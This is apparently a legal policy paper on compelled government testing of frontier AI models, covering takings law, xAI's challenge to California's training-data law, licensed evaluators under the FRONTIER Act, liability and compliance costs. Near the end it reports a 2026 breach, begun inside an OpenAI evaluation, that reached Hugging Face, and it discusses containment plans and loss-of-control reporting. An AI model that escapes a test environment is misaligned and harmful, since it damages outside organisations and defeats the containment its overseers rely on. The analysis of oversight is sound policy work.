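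Much of the case for letting the government test AI models without compensation depends on that exchange, which is clearer under some testing powers than others. A developer that notifies the agency of a planned release resembles a company applying for registration. But S. 2938 could apply as soon as a developer starts a training run, and another bill might let the agency test models used only internally. In either situation, the developer is not asking the government for anything, so a court would have trouble calling its submission voluntary.

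### How rivals pay for pesticide data

The 1978 pesticide law lets companies get paid for reuse of their data without having to sue each time. For ten years, the EPA may not use a company's data on a new active ingredient for another applicant without the company's permission. The EPA may use other data without permission, but for 15 years after submission, a later applicant must offer to pay for them. If the companies cannot agree within 90 days on the amount or a procedure for settling it, either can start binding arbitration. Registration of the newer product goes ahead in the meantime. An original submitter that refuses to take part in the process loses its right to payment.

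The law lets the public obtain safety studies, but a competitor must still pay to rely on one in its own application. The EPA may not give the studies to representatives of multinational pesticide companies unless the submitter consents, and it generally must withhold manufacturing processes.

In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the arbitration system, rejecting pesticide makers' argument that Congress could not give private arbitrators work that belonged to federal judges. The Court reasoned that the right to payment came from a federal regulatory programme, and that judges could still review an award for fraud or misconduct and hear constitutional claims. The statute gives arbitrators no formula for the amount, so they could start from the cost of the studies or from the value of a rival's earlier entry into the market, which might be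 many times higher.

An AI statute could copy this system for cases where one company's test results help another gain clearance, such as when a firm sells a lightly adapted version of a model that its original developer has already tested. The system would not help a developer whose secret became public in an evaluation report, because rivals could use the report to improve their own models without applying for clearance, and so there would be no applicant to charge.

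### Why Massachusetts lost

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, other than tobacco and water, in order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if they had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication could reduce health risks, but they first had to ask the state attorney general whether publishing it would be an unconstitutional taking.

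The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, initially ruled for the state, reasoning that smokers could better assess the risks of their brand, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The court reheard the case and reversed itself in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* in December 2002.

The three judges disagreed on the reasoning. Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, applied the *Penn Central* factors and found a taking. Judge Lipez agreed that those factors were the right test but dissented from the result. Judge Selya also found a taking, but he reasoned that publishing a secret destroys the whole property, so the court did not need to balance the factors. Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that this is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without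 compensation. That makes it an important precedent despite the judges' disagreement.

The pesticide law also allowed publication without payment, so publication alone does not explain the difference. That law gave the public evidence of a product's effects and generally kept the recipe secret, while Massachusetts might have released the recipe itself. Pesticide companies also received registration in return, and often ten years of exclusive use, but Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a lawful product. Torruella wanted a state to show more than a possible public benefit to justify destroying a valuable secret.

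Massachusetts also could not rely on notice, even though any company that submitted a list after 1996 would have known that the state might publish it. Similar notice had been enough to defeat Monsanto's claim over its later data. Lawyers who read *Monsanto* broadly think that clear notice rules out compensation. Musser describes other scholars who think that forcing a company to surrender its secrets to get a licence is an unconstitutional condition, even if the company knows the terms.

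### Raisins and union organizers

Two later Supreme Court decisions strengthened property owners' claims. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had ordered raisin producers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one season, to control the market, and it fined the Horne family for refusing. Eight justices held that the requirement was a physical taking, even though the growers kept a share of any proceeds.

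The government had relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the Hornes accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts answered that selling food, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is an ordinary use of property, and that the government could not treat it as a special benefit granted in exchange for part of the crop. The comparison with pesticides is reasonable for a frontier model that gives working help with a nerve agent, but much weaker for one that is merely large. A bill such as S. 2938 would cover models based on their size.

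*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the rule took the farmers' right to exclude people, even though the visits were temporary. The Court treated this as a *per se* taking, so it did not weigh the *Penn Central* factors.

Because that reasoning seemed to threaten government inspections, the majority set limits on it. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment does not take property, since owners never had a right to refuse a reasonable search. The government may also require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, provided the condition relates to the risk that the product creates and is roughly proportionate to it. The Court's examples included pesticide, drug and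 nuclear inspections. This is a further reason for an AI statute to let developers object to an order before a neutral decision-maker, since a test that satisfies the Fourth Amendment is also much less likely to be a taking.

### xAI's suit against California

The most direct test of how these cases apply to AI is a lawsuit over training data. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative models that Californians can use. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points and any cleaning. The law applies to models released since January 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day.

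xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims:

- **Takings.** xAI argues that its sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets. Publishing them would destroy its right to exclude others, which it calls a *per se* taking under *Cedar Point*. In the alternative, it relies on the *Penn Central* factors. It says that it began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and that the disclosures would help rivals more than consumers.
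- **Speech.** The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, and that the state favours some viewpoints by exempting models built for purposes such as national security. It wants strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.
- **Vagueness.** xAI says that the law does not make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail a developer must give.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He let xAI sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. On takings, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described only what AI companies in general might keep secret and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. On vagueness, he noted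 that xAI used the word "dataset" in its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI's speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which calls for intermediate scrutiny, and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that was not enough to block the law. The speech claim also matters most to other states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad speech ruling could endanger most disclosure laws, whereas a ruling on takings or vagueness would probably affect little beyond this law.

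xAI appealed, and the judge paused his own proceedings. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical and cited rulings that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of the three, Danielle Forrest, nevertheless asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

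No court has decided whether forced disclosure of AI training data is a taking. xAI lost because it offered too little evidence. A better-prepared developer could supply more, though that may be difficult under the law xAI challenged. The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that a summary must reveal secrets. A developer ordered to disclose model weights would not have this problem, because it could identify the secret by naming the file.

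### Four situations an evaluating body will face

Confidential testing by query seems unlikely to require compensation, because the developer runs the model on its own servers, the evaluators see only its answers, and rivals learn nothing. A developer might argue that officials are occupying its computers much as the union organizers entered the farms in *Cedar Point*, but that decision's allowance for inspections is a strong reply if the test concerns a listed danger and lasts a limited number of days. The reply would be weaker if the agency used S. 2938 to test for effects on "healthy labor markets", because such a test is much less closely connected to the product's danger. Ordinary staff and computing costs are also unlikely to amount to a taking, because businesses routinely bear the cost of complying with safety rules.

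Lawyers are most likely to disagree about whether the government owes compensation when an agency holds a copy of a model's weights. The developer would cite *Horne*, because the government would physically possess the product. The government would reply that the Hornes lost their raisins, whereas the developer still has its model, and that inspectors routinely take samples of drugs and pesticides. But unlike a tin of pesticide, a copy of the weights can be used to make more copies. *Monsanto* doesn't settle the matter, because the company objected to what the EPA would do with its data after receiving it and did not claim that handing the data over was itself a taking.

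Even if a court found a taking, the payment might be small. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the state owed nothing to clients whose pooled deposits had earned interest for legal aid, because the clients could not have earned any net interest themselves. If an agency kept a model's weights encrypted for ten days, ran one test and deleted them, the developer would struggle to prove a loss.

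The theft of a model's weights is the worst loss a developer could suffer from an evaluation, and takings law would probably not cover it. Under the Takings Clause, the government is generally liable for the intended or natural results of its authorized acts, and it would argue that a theft by hackers is neither. A negligence suit would also be difficult, because federal law protects many agency policy decisions from such suits.

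Whether the government must compensate a developer for publishing a finding depends on the kind of loss it causes. According to a footnote in *Monsanto*, a company has no takings claim for sales it loses because the public learns that its product is harmful. A trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over rivals, so only the loss of that advantage counts. An agency could therefore publish that a model helps novices make a nerve agent without owing compensation for the sales lost as a result. But if the report also explained how the developer had trained its filters, rivals could copy the method and the developer would have a plausible claim. The claim would be strong if Congress had promised to keep the method secret, and open to dispute if Congress had warned that the agency might publish it.

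It is harder to tell which disclosures require compensation for AI than for pesticides because small details can reveal a great deal. Musser notes that outsiders can train a cheaper model to imitate another from its inputs and outputs, and can use targeted prompts to test whether particular material was in the training data. A report that printed thousands of a model's answers could give rivals some of what they would otherwise have to pay for. Scores and a few examples would support the report's findings with less risk.

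Reuse by the government for its own ends is the least safe of the four. Suppose an agency tests a model for chemical risks and then keeps it to analyse intelligence reports, or passes the training code to a contractor building a military model. The agency has gained a product that other customers pay for, and a court can easily measure the loss by the price of a licence. If the licence cost $2 million a month and the agency used the model for six months, the developer could start by claiming $12 million.

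The law is less clear if the statute does not address reuse. Under the majority's reasoning about data from before 1972, a developer that received no promise could not reasonably expect officials to use its secrets only for testing. The developer would reply that *Horne* covers the use of its product regardless of any promise. The developer would probably have the stronger argument about weights, and the government the stronger one about information such as the cost figures in the developer's records. S. 2938 has no purpose limit, so developers would have to make these arguments in court.

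### Suing for money instead of stopping the test

A developer generally cannot use the Takings Clause to stop a federal evaluation, because the Fifth Amendment does not require the government to pay in advance. Courts will not ordinarily block a lawful taking if the owner can sue for compensation later. The Tucker Act allows companies to bring constitutional claims for money against the United States in a specialist court. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that this remedy was still available and that the trial judge had been wrong to stop the EPA. A developer that wants to prevent a test needs another argument, such as that the agency exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Fourth Amendment.

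States are different because federal courts generally cannot order them to pay damages, and neither Massachusetts nor California had set up a way to compensate the companies. This explains why the tobacco companies and xAI asked for injunctions. Holland & Knight (2004), a law firm's analysis of the tobacco case, notes that the court granted an injunction and no money. A federal testing law would be much harder to block on this ground.

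*Horne* shows how Congress could lose that advantage by accident. The Supreme Court read the farm law's own dispute procedure as replacing the Tucker Act for raisin handlers, so the Hornes could refuse to hand over the crop and raise the taking as a defence to the fine. If an AI statute sent every dispute to a special tribunal without mentioning compensation, a developer could refuse to hand over its weights and try the same defence. Congress can avoid this by stating in the statute that the Tucker Act remains available.

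A drafter who cared only about avoiding payment might promise developers nothing. Musser suggests that refusing to promise continued secrecy can give the government cover to disclose information later. That follows from *Monsanto*, but it would be a poor bargain for a testing programme. Developers would hand over less and contest more, and *Philip Morris* shows that a court might still find a taking. A narrow promise that the agency expects to keep is better, and a few clauses would make it work:

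- **Notice before submission.** Before the developer hands anything over, each order should repeat the statute's list of what the agency may publish or share. Developers would then be in Monsanto's position after 1978.
- **No change to the terms afterwards.** Later amendments should apply only to material submitted later. This matters immediately, because developers have already given the government's AI testing centre access to models under voluntary agreements. If those agreements promise confidentiality and a new law lets officials reuse the results, Congress will have recreated the middle period in *Monsanto*.
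- **A purpose limit.** The evaluating body should face the same limits on its own use of the material as the agencies that receive it, including an express ban on using it to train or improve another model.
- **A deletion date.** The deletion deadline that guards against copying also makes the agency's possession look more like an inspection, and it reduces any loss.
- **A claims procedure.** Developers should be able to take a claim to an arbitrator first and sue for any shortfall. Musser argues that such a procedure makes a court less likely to strike down the whole statute. He credits *Monsanto* with approving the pesticide version, though the Court declined to rule on it until *Union Carbide* a year later.
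- **Liability for theft.** Congress should make the government pay if someone steals a developer's weights from a federal system, whether or not the theft counts as a taking.

The liability clause would be the most expensive promise, and the Treasury would probably resist it. A frontier model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Congress could cap the payment, but the developer would then bear any loss above the cap. The agency can avoid most of the risk of having to pay by testing on the developer's servers, and a statute that made it pay for stolen copies would give its officials a financial reason to do so.

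## Choosing and controlling outside evaluators

Congress can have officials run a compelled evaluation, hire a contractor to run it, or license private firms that developers must hire. The choice affects who sees the developer's secrets, who can put pressure on the evaluator, and whom an injured person can sue.

### Officials, contractors or licensed firms

| Who tests | Secrecy | Independence | Capacity | Accountability |
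|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | The Trade Secrets Act applies, and staff can hold clearances | No fees from developers, but a risk of political pressure | Limited by budgets and federal pay | Courts can review the agency's decisions |
| Contractors | Mostly contract terms | The agency chooses and pays, but the firm may want developers' business too | Can grow quickly for one task | The agency remains responsible for the order |
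| Licensed evaluators | Licence and contract terms | The developer usually chooses and pays | Depends on how many firms enter the market | Loss of licence, and any lawsuits Congress allows |

Government staff are still the natural choice for weapons tests, but they are few. A contractor can add people quickly, as Scale AI did for the chemistry questions, and does not depend on the developer for its fee. The contract should bar the firm from selling services to the same developer for some time before and after the test.

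Licensed evaluators are better suited to the broader question of whether a company manages its risks well. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing evaluators would keep improving their methods and that the government could remove those whose work failed. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King also prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law.

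Competition among evaluators works less well when a company chooses its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A developer could similarly favour the evaluator that asks the fewest questions. Congress could have the evaluating body assign a licensed firm and set its fee, while letting the developer object to a firm with a conflict of interest.

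OpenAI backed mandatory third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that outside evaluators work inside companies with "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. These evaluators would see decisions as staff made them, but after a few years with the same team they might come to share its assumptions, so a statute should require them to rotate.

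### Which developers would need an evaluator

The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. It counts their affiliates' money as well as their own over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Annual audit |
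| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. One that had spent $8 billion but earned only $40 million would need no outside evaluator. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap, because a company that spends that much can afford a review. The sponsors' June draft required a licensed evaluator for every large developer, according to a bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, so the July bill narrowed the duty considerably.

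The annual audit under section 4(c) checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

A licensed evaluator has a harder job because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Its work also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The bill does not expressly require the evaluator to test a model, but a firm applying for a licence must list the benchmarks it proposes to use.

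The duty to hire a licensed evaluator starts a year after the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security first licenses a firm with room for a client, or 90 days after a developer reaches the top tier, whichever is later. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If officials used all of that time, no developer would have to hire an evaluator until at least 18 months after enactment. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the market has enough evaluators, but the bill provides no substitute if there are too few. Congress could set a date after which government staff would do the evaluations.

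### What the evaluator may see and must report

Section 5(e) entitles a licensed evaluator to "timely access upon request" to unredacted material, records, staff, systems and any other information that is reasonably necessary. The developer may impose security protocols only if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The evaluator must include any material limit on access in its report, a requirement that should discourage excessive restrictions.

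Section 5(e) does not clearly cover dangerous model outputs. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent is not obviously a trade secret or business information, so the developer would have a weak basis for restricting copies of it. Section 4(c) lets a developer protect national security and public safety during the annual audit, including by banning copying. Section 5(e) should add the same two grounds.

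A developer that wrongly refuses a request could owe up to $1 million a day. A court would have to impose the fine, but the bill offers no quick ruling on a disputed request while the potential fine grows. The Fourth Amendment probably still applies when the government uses a private evaluator. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. Developers should therefore have the same right to object before fines accrue as they would have against an agency's order.

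The evaluator reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This prevents the developer from pressing for a softer draft, but also from correcting factual errors before officials read the report. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on that response. The developer must send the government a post-assessment report, including the opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

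Two provisions allow more frequent reviews. An evaluator that learns its earlier finding is no longer valid must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. These purposes limit the power, but unlike the EPA when it orders a chemical test, the Under Secretary does not have to explain in writing why existing reports are insufficient.

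The evaluator also decides whether to report more often than every six months. If it earns a fee for each report, it has a financial reason to do so. More frequent reporting should require the Under Secretary's approval, except when the evaluator finds an urgent danger.

### What accounting law adds

The closest American precedent for licensing outside evaluators is the oversight of auditors by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed the Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, having hidden debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron in 2000 for other services than for auditing its accounts. The Act bars auditors from selling many of those services to audit clients and requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years. The board also inspects audit firms' work,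 and does so every year for firms that audit more than 100 public companies.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of these details to regulation. Section 3(c) calls for rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and requires the Under Secretary to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry. Yet an evaluator's main customers would be the few companies in the top tier. Congress could strengthen the independence finding by barring evaluators from consulting for developers and capping the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer.

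The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified fail to achieve adequate mitigation. The evaluator can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. Revocation could also be impractical if there are few evaluators. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the number of large accounting firms fell from five to four, and regulators had to worry about losing another. Fines and orders to redo an assessment would give officials milder penalties to use before revocation.

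Regular inspection would help officials catch poor work before a model fails. The FRONTIER Act makes evaluators keep supporting material for five years and lets officials read it, but nothing requires anyone to read it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and genuinely independent verification.

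Accounting board staff who moved to the audit firm KPMG, and one who hoped to, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG used the lists to prepare, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A developer could exploit an evaluator's secret test questions in the same way. The temporary ban on joining a developer should therefore cover evaluators who know the questions as well as those who have seen a rival's code.

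State law currently requires less. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance with frontier safeguards from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but not to undergo audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists both among the laws that the July bill was meant to override. If Trahan's November revision leaves stricter state laws standing, one audit should satisfy both governments where their requirements overlap.

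### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' employees for much of its work certifying aircraft. These employees check designs on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire and keeps design secrets inside the company.

Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the weakness of that system. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down automatically, relying on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings activated the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House committee investigation in 2020 found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In an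 internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of employees in that role reported undue pressure.

Congress tightened the system in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual representatives and forbidding companies to interfere with their work. Licensed AI evaluators would be more independent because they would not be the developer's employees. Test orders that leave the testing to the company are much closer to the Boeing arrangement, and embedded evaluators would be too if the company controlled their pay or careers. In both cases, the testers should be able to contact the agency directly without telling the company.

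The agency also needs enough technical staff to know when an evaluator has missed something. FAA officials had the legal power to question the software but didn't understand it well enough to do so. An AI agency that only read evaluators' reports could end up in the same position, so its staff should repeat a sample of the tests.

### Keeping the final decision with the government

The Constitution also limits Congress's power to delegate government authority to private bodies. A private body may advise a federal agency, but courts are wary of letting it exercise government power unless the agency can supervise and overrule it. Courts are particularly suspicious when companies regulate their competitors, which is another reason to require evaluators to be independent of the AI industry.

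*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how much private help the Supreme Court will let federal agencies use. Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' contributions. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the nonprofit worked under the FCC's rules and the commission kept the final decision. It did so even though the estimates are approved automatically if the FCC doesn't act within 14 days.

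In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington limited a private regulator's power to act before government review. FINRA is a private organisation that most American securities brokers must join. It tried to expel Alpine through a fast procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review it. In a preliminary ruling, the court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before that review, because expulsion would put the firm out of business, but let FINRA's own hearing continue.

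As introduced, the FRONTIER Act should pass this test. Evaluators recommend changes that the developer has no duty to make. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and section 8(b)(4) gives the Secretary the final decision on an emergency order.

That restraint also leaves a gap, because officials cannot order a company to fix a serious weakness unless it threatens imminent catastrophe. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Such an order would be sound if an official reviewed the evidence, considered the developer's reply and signed the findings. Requiring a private evaluator to certify every model before release would be much riskier, because a refusal would take effect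 at once, as Alpine's expulsion would have.

The definition of adequate mitigation requires the evaluator to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimating the probability that a model helps someone build a weapon is technical work, but deciding how many lives a useful product may put at risk is a policy choice. The Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for assessments and should use them to set the acceptable level of risk, leaving evaluators to judge whether a company meets it.

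### Who answers for a leak or a wrong finding

Section 5(q) gives licensed evaluators immunity from claims for losses related to the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue even an evaluator that had deliberately ignored the danger. An evaluator that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct.

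There is a reasonable argument for limiting evaluators' liability. A firm paid a few million dollars for an assessment could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions, and without some limit there might be no evaluators. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That law also created a fund for people seriously injured by those products, but the FRONTIER Act includes no such fund.

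The immunity does not cover ordinary leaks, so a developer could sue an evaluator for breach of contract or under trade secret law. A licensed firm also remains responsible for an assessment if it hires a subcontractor. But a small nonprofit could not compensate a developer for stolen weights. If the thief then used the model to cause a catastrophe, the evaluator might argue that section 5(q) also protected it from the developer's claim. Congress should exclude breaches of confidentiality from the immunity and require evaluators to carry insurance.

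A developer may be able to sue an evaluator for losses if it wrongly calls a model dangerous, subject to their contract, but the families of people who die after it wrongly calls a model safe almost certainly cannot sue. An evaluator that also depends on the developer for its fee therefore has good reason to be lenient. Congress could protect honest unfavorable findings from developers' lawsuits and let victims recover for gross negligence up to the limit of the evaluator's insurance.

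Evaluators who deliberately lie should face a clearer penalty. The bill forbids them from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact, but its daily fines apply only to developers. Officials could revoke the evaluator's licence, seek an injunction or use the general law against lying to the government. Extending the fines to evaluators would be a small change.

### When the test itself causes harm

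Several evaluations in 2026 affected organisations that had no part in them. The best-known case is the July breach at Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI internal evaluation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded by seeking to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

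The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not have covered it. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems offered to third parties (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The testing exclusion makes sense for bad behaviour that stays inside a test, but it should end when the model affects an outsider. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it requires developers to report a loss of control whether or not it happens during a test.

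Neither bill specifies who would pay for an accident during a compelled test, and an injured outsider might find that everyone has a defence. The developer would argue that the government ordered the test. An evaluator working for the agency could invoke a rule that protects contractors who properly carry out federal instructions. The government would rely on its protection for policy decisions, and it is generally not liable for a contractor's negligence. A licensed evaluator might also claim immunity under section 5(q). It would probably be liable for $100 million of damage but might be immune for $2 billion, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts above $1 billion.

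The developer also cannot assume the government would reimburse it. During the Vietnam War, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under contracts that the government compelled through the Defense Production Act. They later settled veterans' claims for $180 million, and two of them asked the government to cover their costs. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected their claims. The Act gives a company that obeys an order a defence against lawsuits, but the Court held that this was not a promise by the government to pay if the company settled or lost.

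Each party should be responsible for the parts of the test it controls. Each order should include a written containment plan that names who will secure the test environment, who can stop the test and who will warn outsiders. The developer would pay if it failed to isolate its own servers as agreed, and the evaluator would pay if it departed from the plan. If both followed the plan and the plan still failed, the government would pay because it chose to require the test. Outsiders harmed by a test should be able to claim from the government first, since they cannot easily find out what went wrong. The government could then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

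An unsafe test plan should also be a ground for objecting to the order, and testing should not begin until the objection is decided. The statute should state that a test order never authorises access to a third party's systems without that party's consent.

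## Limiting cost and delay

A compelled evaluation can satisfy every rule on access and secrecy and still cost the developer a great deal of money. It uses staff time and computing, requires paperwork, and may delay a product that is ready to sell. General federal law limits mainly the paperwork, which is probably the cheapest of these burdens.

Computing for automated tests can be cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led comparison of AI agents, reported in 2025 that 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Studies with volunteers take much longer than automated tests. A randomised trial of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory biology ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants. An agency with a 30-day limit could not repeat that trial and would have to run a smaller study, which would detect only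 a large effect.

The government's spending per evaluation can only be roughly estimated. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026. If its budget was $10 million a year throughout, as AP reported for 2026, the centre spent at most about $440,000 per evaluation on average. That figure excludes staff lent by other agencies and the developers' own spending, which they rarely publish.

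### What the general burden laws do

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year. The agency must estimate how long answering will take, take public comments and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If a request lacks a valid OMB control number, the government cannot penalise a company for ignoring it.

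The Paperwork Reduction Act covers requests for information from ten or more persons, and OMB's rules mostly prevent an agency from avoiding it because few companies build frontier models. The rules treat any reporting duty in a rule of general application as covering ten or more, and they presume the same of questions sent to all or most of an industry. A test order addressed to one developer about one model would still usually fall outside the Act. The Act also exempts intelligence activities, which might include some of the NSA's work, and courts have generally refused to use it to excuse a company from a duty that a statute itself imposes. Even where the Act applies, it does not cap the cost or limit how long a release must wait.

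The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyse how a new rule would affect small businesses, unless the agency certifies that the effect will not be significant. It does not cover individual orders, and hardly any frontier developers are small businesses. Official definitions of a small business that used revenue set the limit at no more than $47 million a year in 2024. The House discussion draft's $500 million revenue threshold is more than ten times that.

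### The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate

The best official figure for paperwork comes from the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under the Defense Production Act. The rule would have required any company that ran or planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquired a very large computing cluster, to notify the department every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). The department would then have sent the company questions about training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.

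Developers would have had 30 days to answer a request, 14 days to complete an inadequate reply and seven days to clarify it. A company that received one request of each kind could have spent 51 days of a 91-day quarter responding. After its last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

The department estimated that companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year, but didn't break this down by company or task. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If five did, each would spend 1,000 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the total cost to the industry would be $750,000 a year.

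Neither burden law led to much scrutiny of these numbers. The department planned to use an existing OMB approval for its industrial surveys, and believed the extra hours required no change to that approval's burden estimate. It also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small firms, because every covered company was a "well-resourced" technology business. That was a fair judgment, but it meant the department did not have to analyse cheaper alternatives. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of a compelled evaluation, because the rule sought the results of tests developers had already run.

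The proposal came from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the order "now-repealed". *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in November 2024, and no final version appears to have followed. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is unchanged, so a later administration could propose similar reporting requirements.

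### Why early estimates go wrong

Official cost estimates can be far too low, as happened with Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the accounting law that created the audit board. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to check them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected the managers' assessment to cost the average company about $91,000 a year. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million.

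The figures are not fully comparable, because the surveyed companies were large and their total included about $1.3 million in auditors' fees. Without those fees, the average was still about $3 million, more than 30 times the official estimate. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that smaller companies paid more in proportion to their size, with median audit fees of $1.14 per $100 of revenue at the smallest public companies and $0.13 at the largest.

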